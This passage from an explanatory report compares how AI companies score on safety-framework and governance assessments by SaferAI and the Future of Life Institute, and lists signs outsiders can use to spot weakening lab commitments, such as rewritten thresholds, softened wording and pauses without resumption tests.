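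The frameworks did best on procedures for deciding whether to go ahead with developing or deploying a model, where ten of the 12 scored at least 50 per cent. No company scored above 50 per cent on having a firm policy of halting development when safeguards fall short, and eight scored 25 per cent or less. Only G42 had a dedicated management committee for risk, and only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. No company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

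These scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they do, so a careful lab will score badly if it publishes little, and making promises can be enough for a careless lab to score well. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came second on governance. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which still contained the promise to pause.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is newer and broader. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using company documents, news reports, test results and survey responses. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. The table compares the two assessments for the five companies in both.

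| Company | SaferAI, overall | SaferAI, governance | Index, safety framework | Index, governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | B− | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C | C− |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | C− | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | D | F |

In the index, the institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. The institute also found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives. The index's evidence ended on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's second Risk Report.

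Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its graders share its concerns. Mistral, which got an F, told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the grades don't certify how safely a model performs in use. The institute's grades depend more on expert opinion than SaferAI's scores do, but the graders could consider a company's conduct as well as its promises. SaferAI's criteria are more useful for checking a mandate because they show which provisions are missing.

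### Signs of failure that outsiders can see

Some labs rewrite a threshold as their models approach it, as Anthropic did in February 2026. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. In August xAI published the final framework without those thresholds. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded more kinds of insider from the threats its ASL-3 security had to withstand, eight days before it first put that standard into effect.

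A revision can be an improvement, since the old threshold may have measured the wrong thing. Anthropic at least publishes a log of its changes, usually with reasons. To check a revision, an outsider can apply the old rule to the lab's newest model. If the old rule would have required a delay and the new one doesn't, the lab should have to justify the difference.

Changes in wording are easy to miss. Google DeepMind once gave a doubling of the pace of AI development as an example of what would cross one of its thresholds, but later dropped the figure and kept only "substantially accelerating". xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments. Someone without access to the lab can compare two versions of a framework in an afternoon.

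A reviewer who has never refused a proposal is another warning sign, though a short record proves little. If one proposal in ten deserves refusal, a competent reviewer would approve 20 in a row about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12) and 40 in a row about 1.5 per cent of the time. Staff may also withdraw weak proposals before anyone formally refuses them, so a lab should publish how often its reviewers demanded changes or delays. Zico Kolter's testimony that his committee had formally requested two delays is more informative than OpenAI's description of the committee's powers.

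Outsiders should also worry if a lab announces a pause without a test for ending it. OpenAI published no test for its two-week pause in the summer of 2026, but in September it stated its conditions for resuming while training was still stopped. The Future of Life Institute found the same gap in the industry's proposals for a joint pause, which didn't specify what would start the pause, what would end it or who would judge.

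The hardest failure to spot is having nobody responsible for the decision to keep scaling, because a lab can continue without ever formally making that decision. Google DeepMind's framework used to name three internal councils involved in governing the risks it covers, but the company replaced their names with "appropriate governance function". An outsider can ask any lab who must approve its next large training run and what evidence would lead that person to refuse. If the lab can only describe how it approves releases, it has not written the mandate for scaling.
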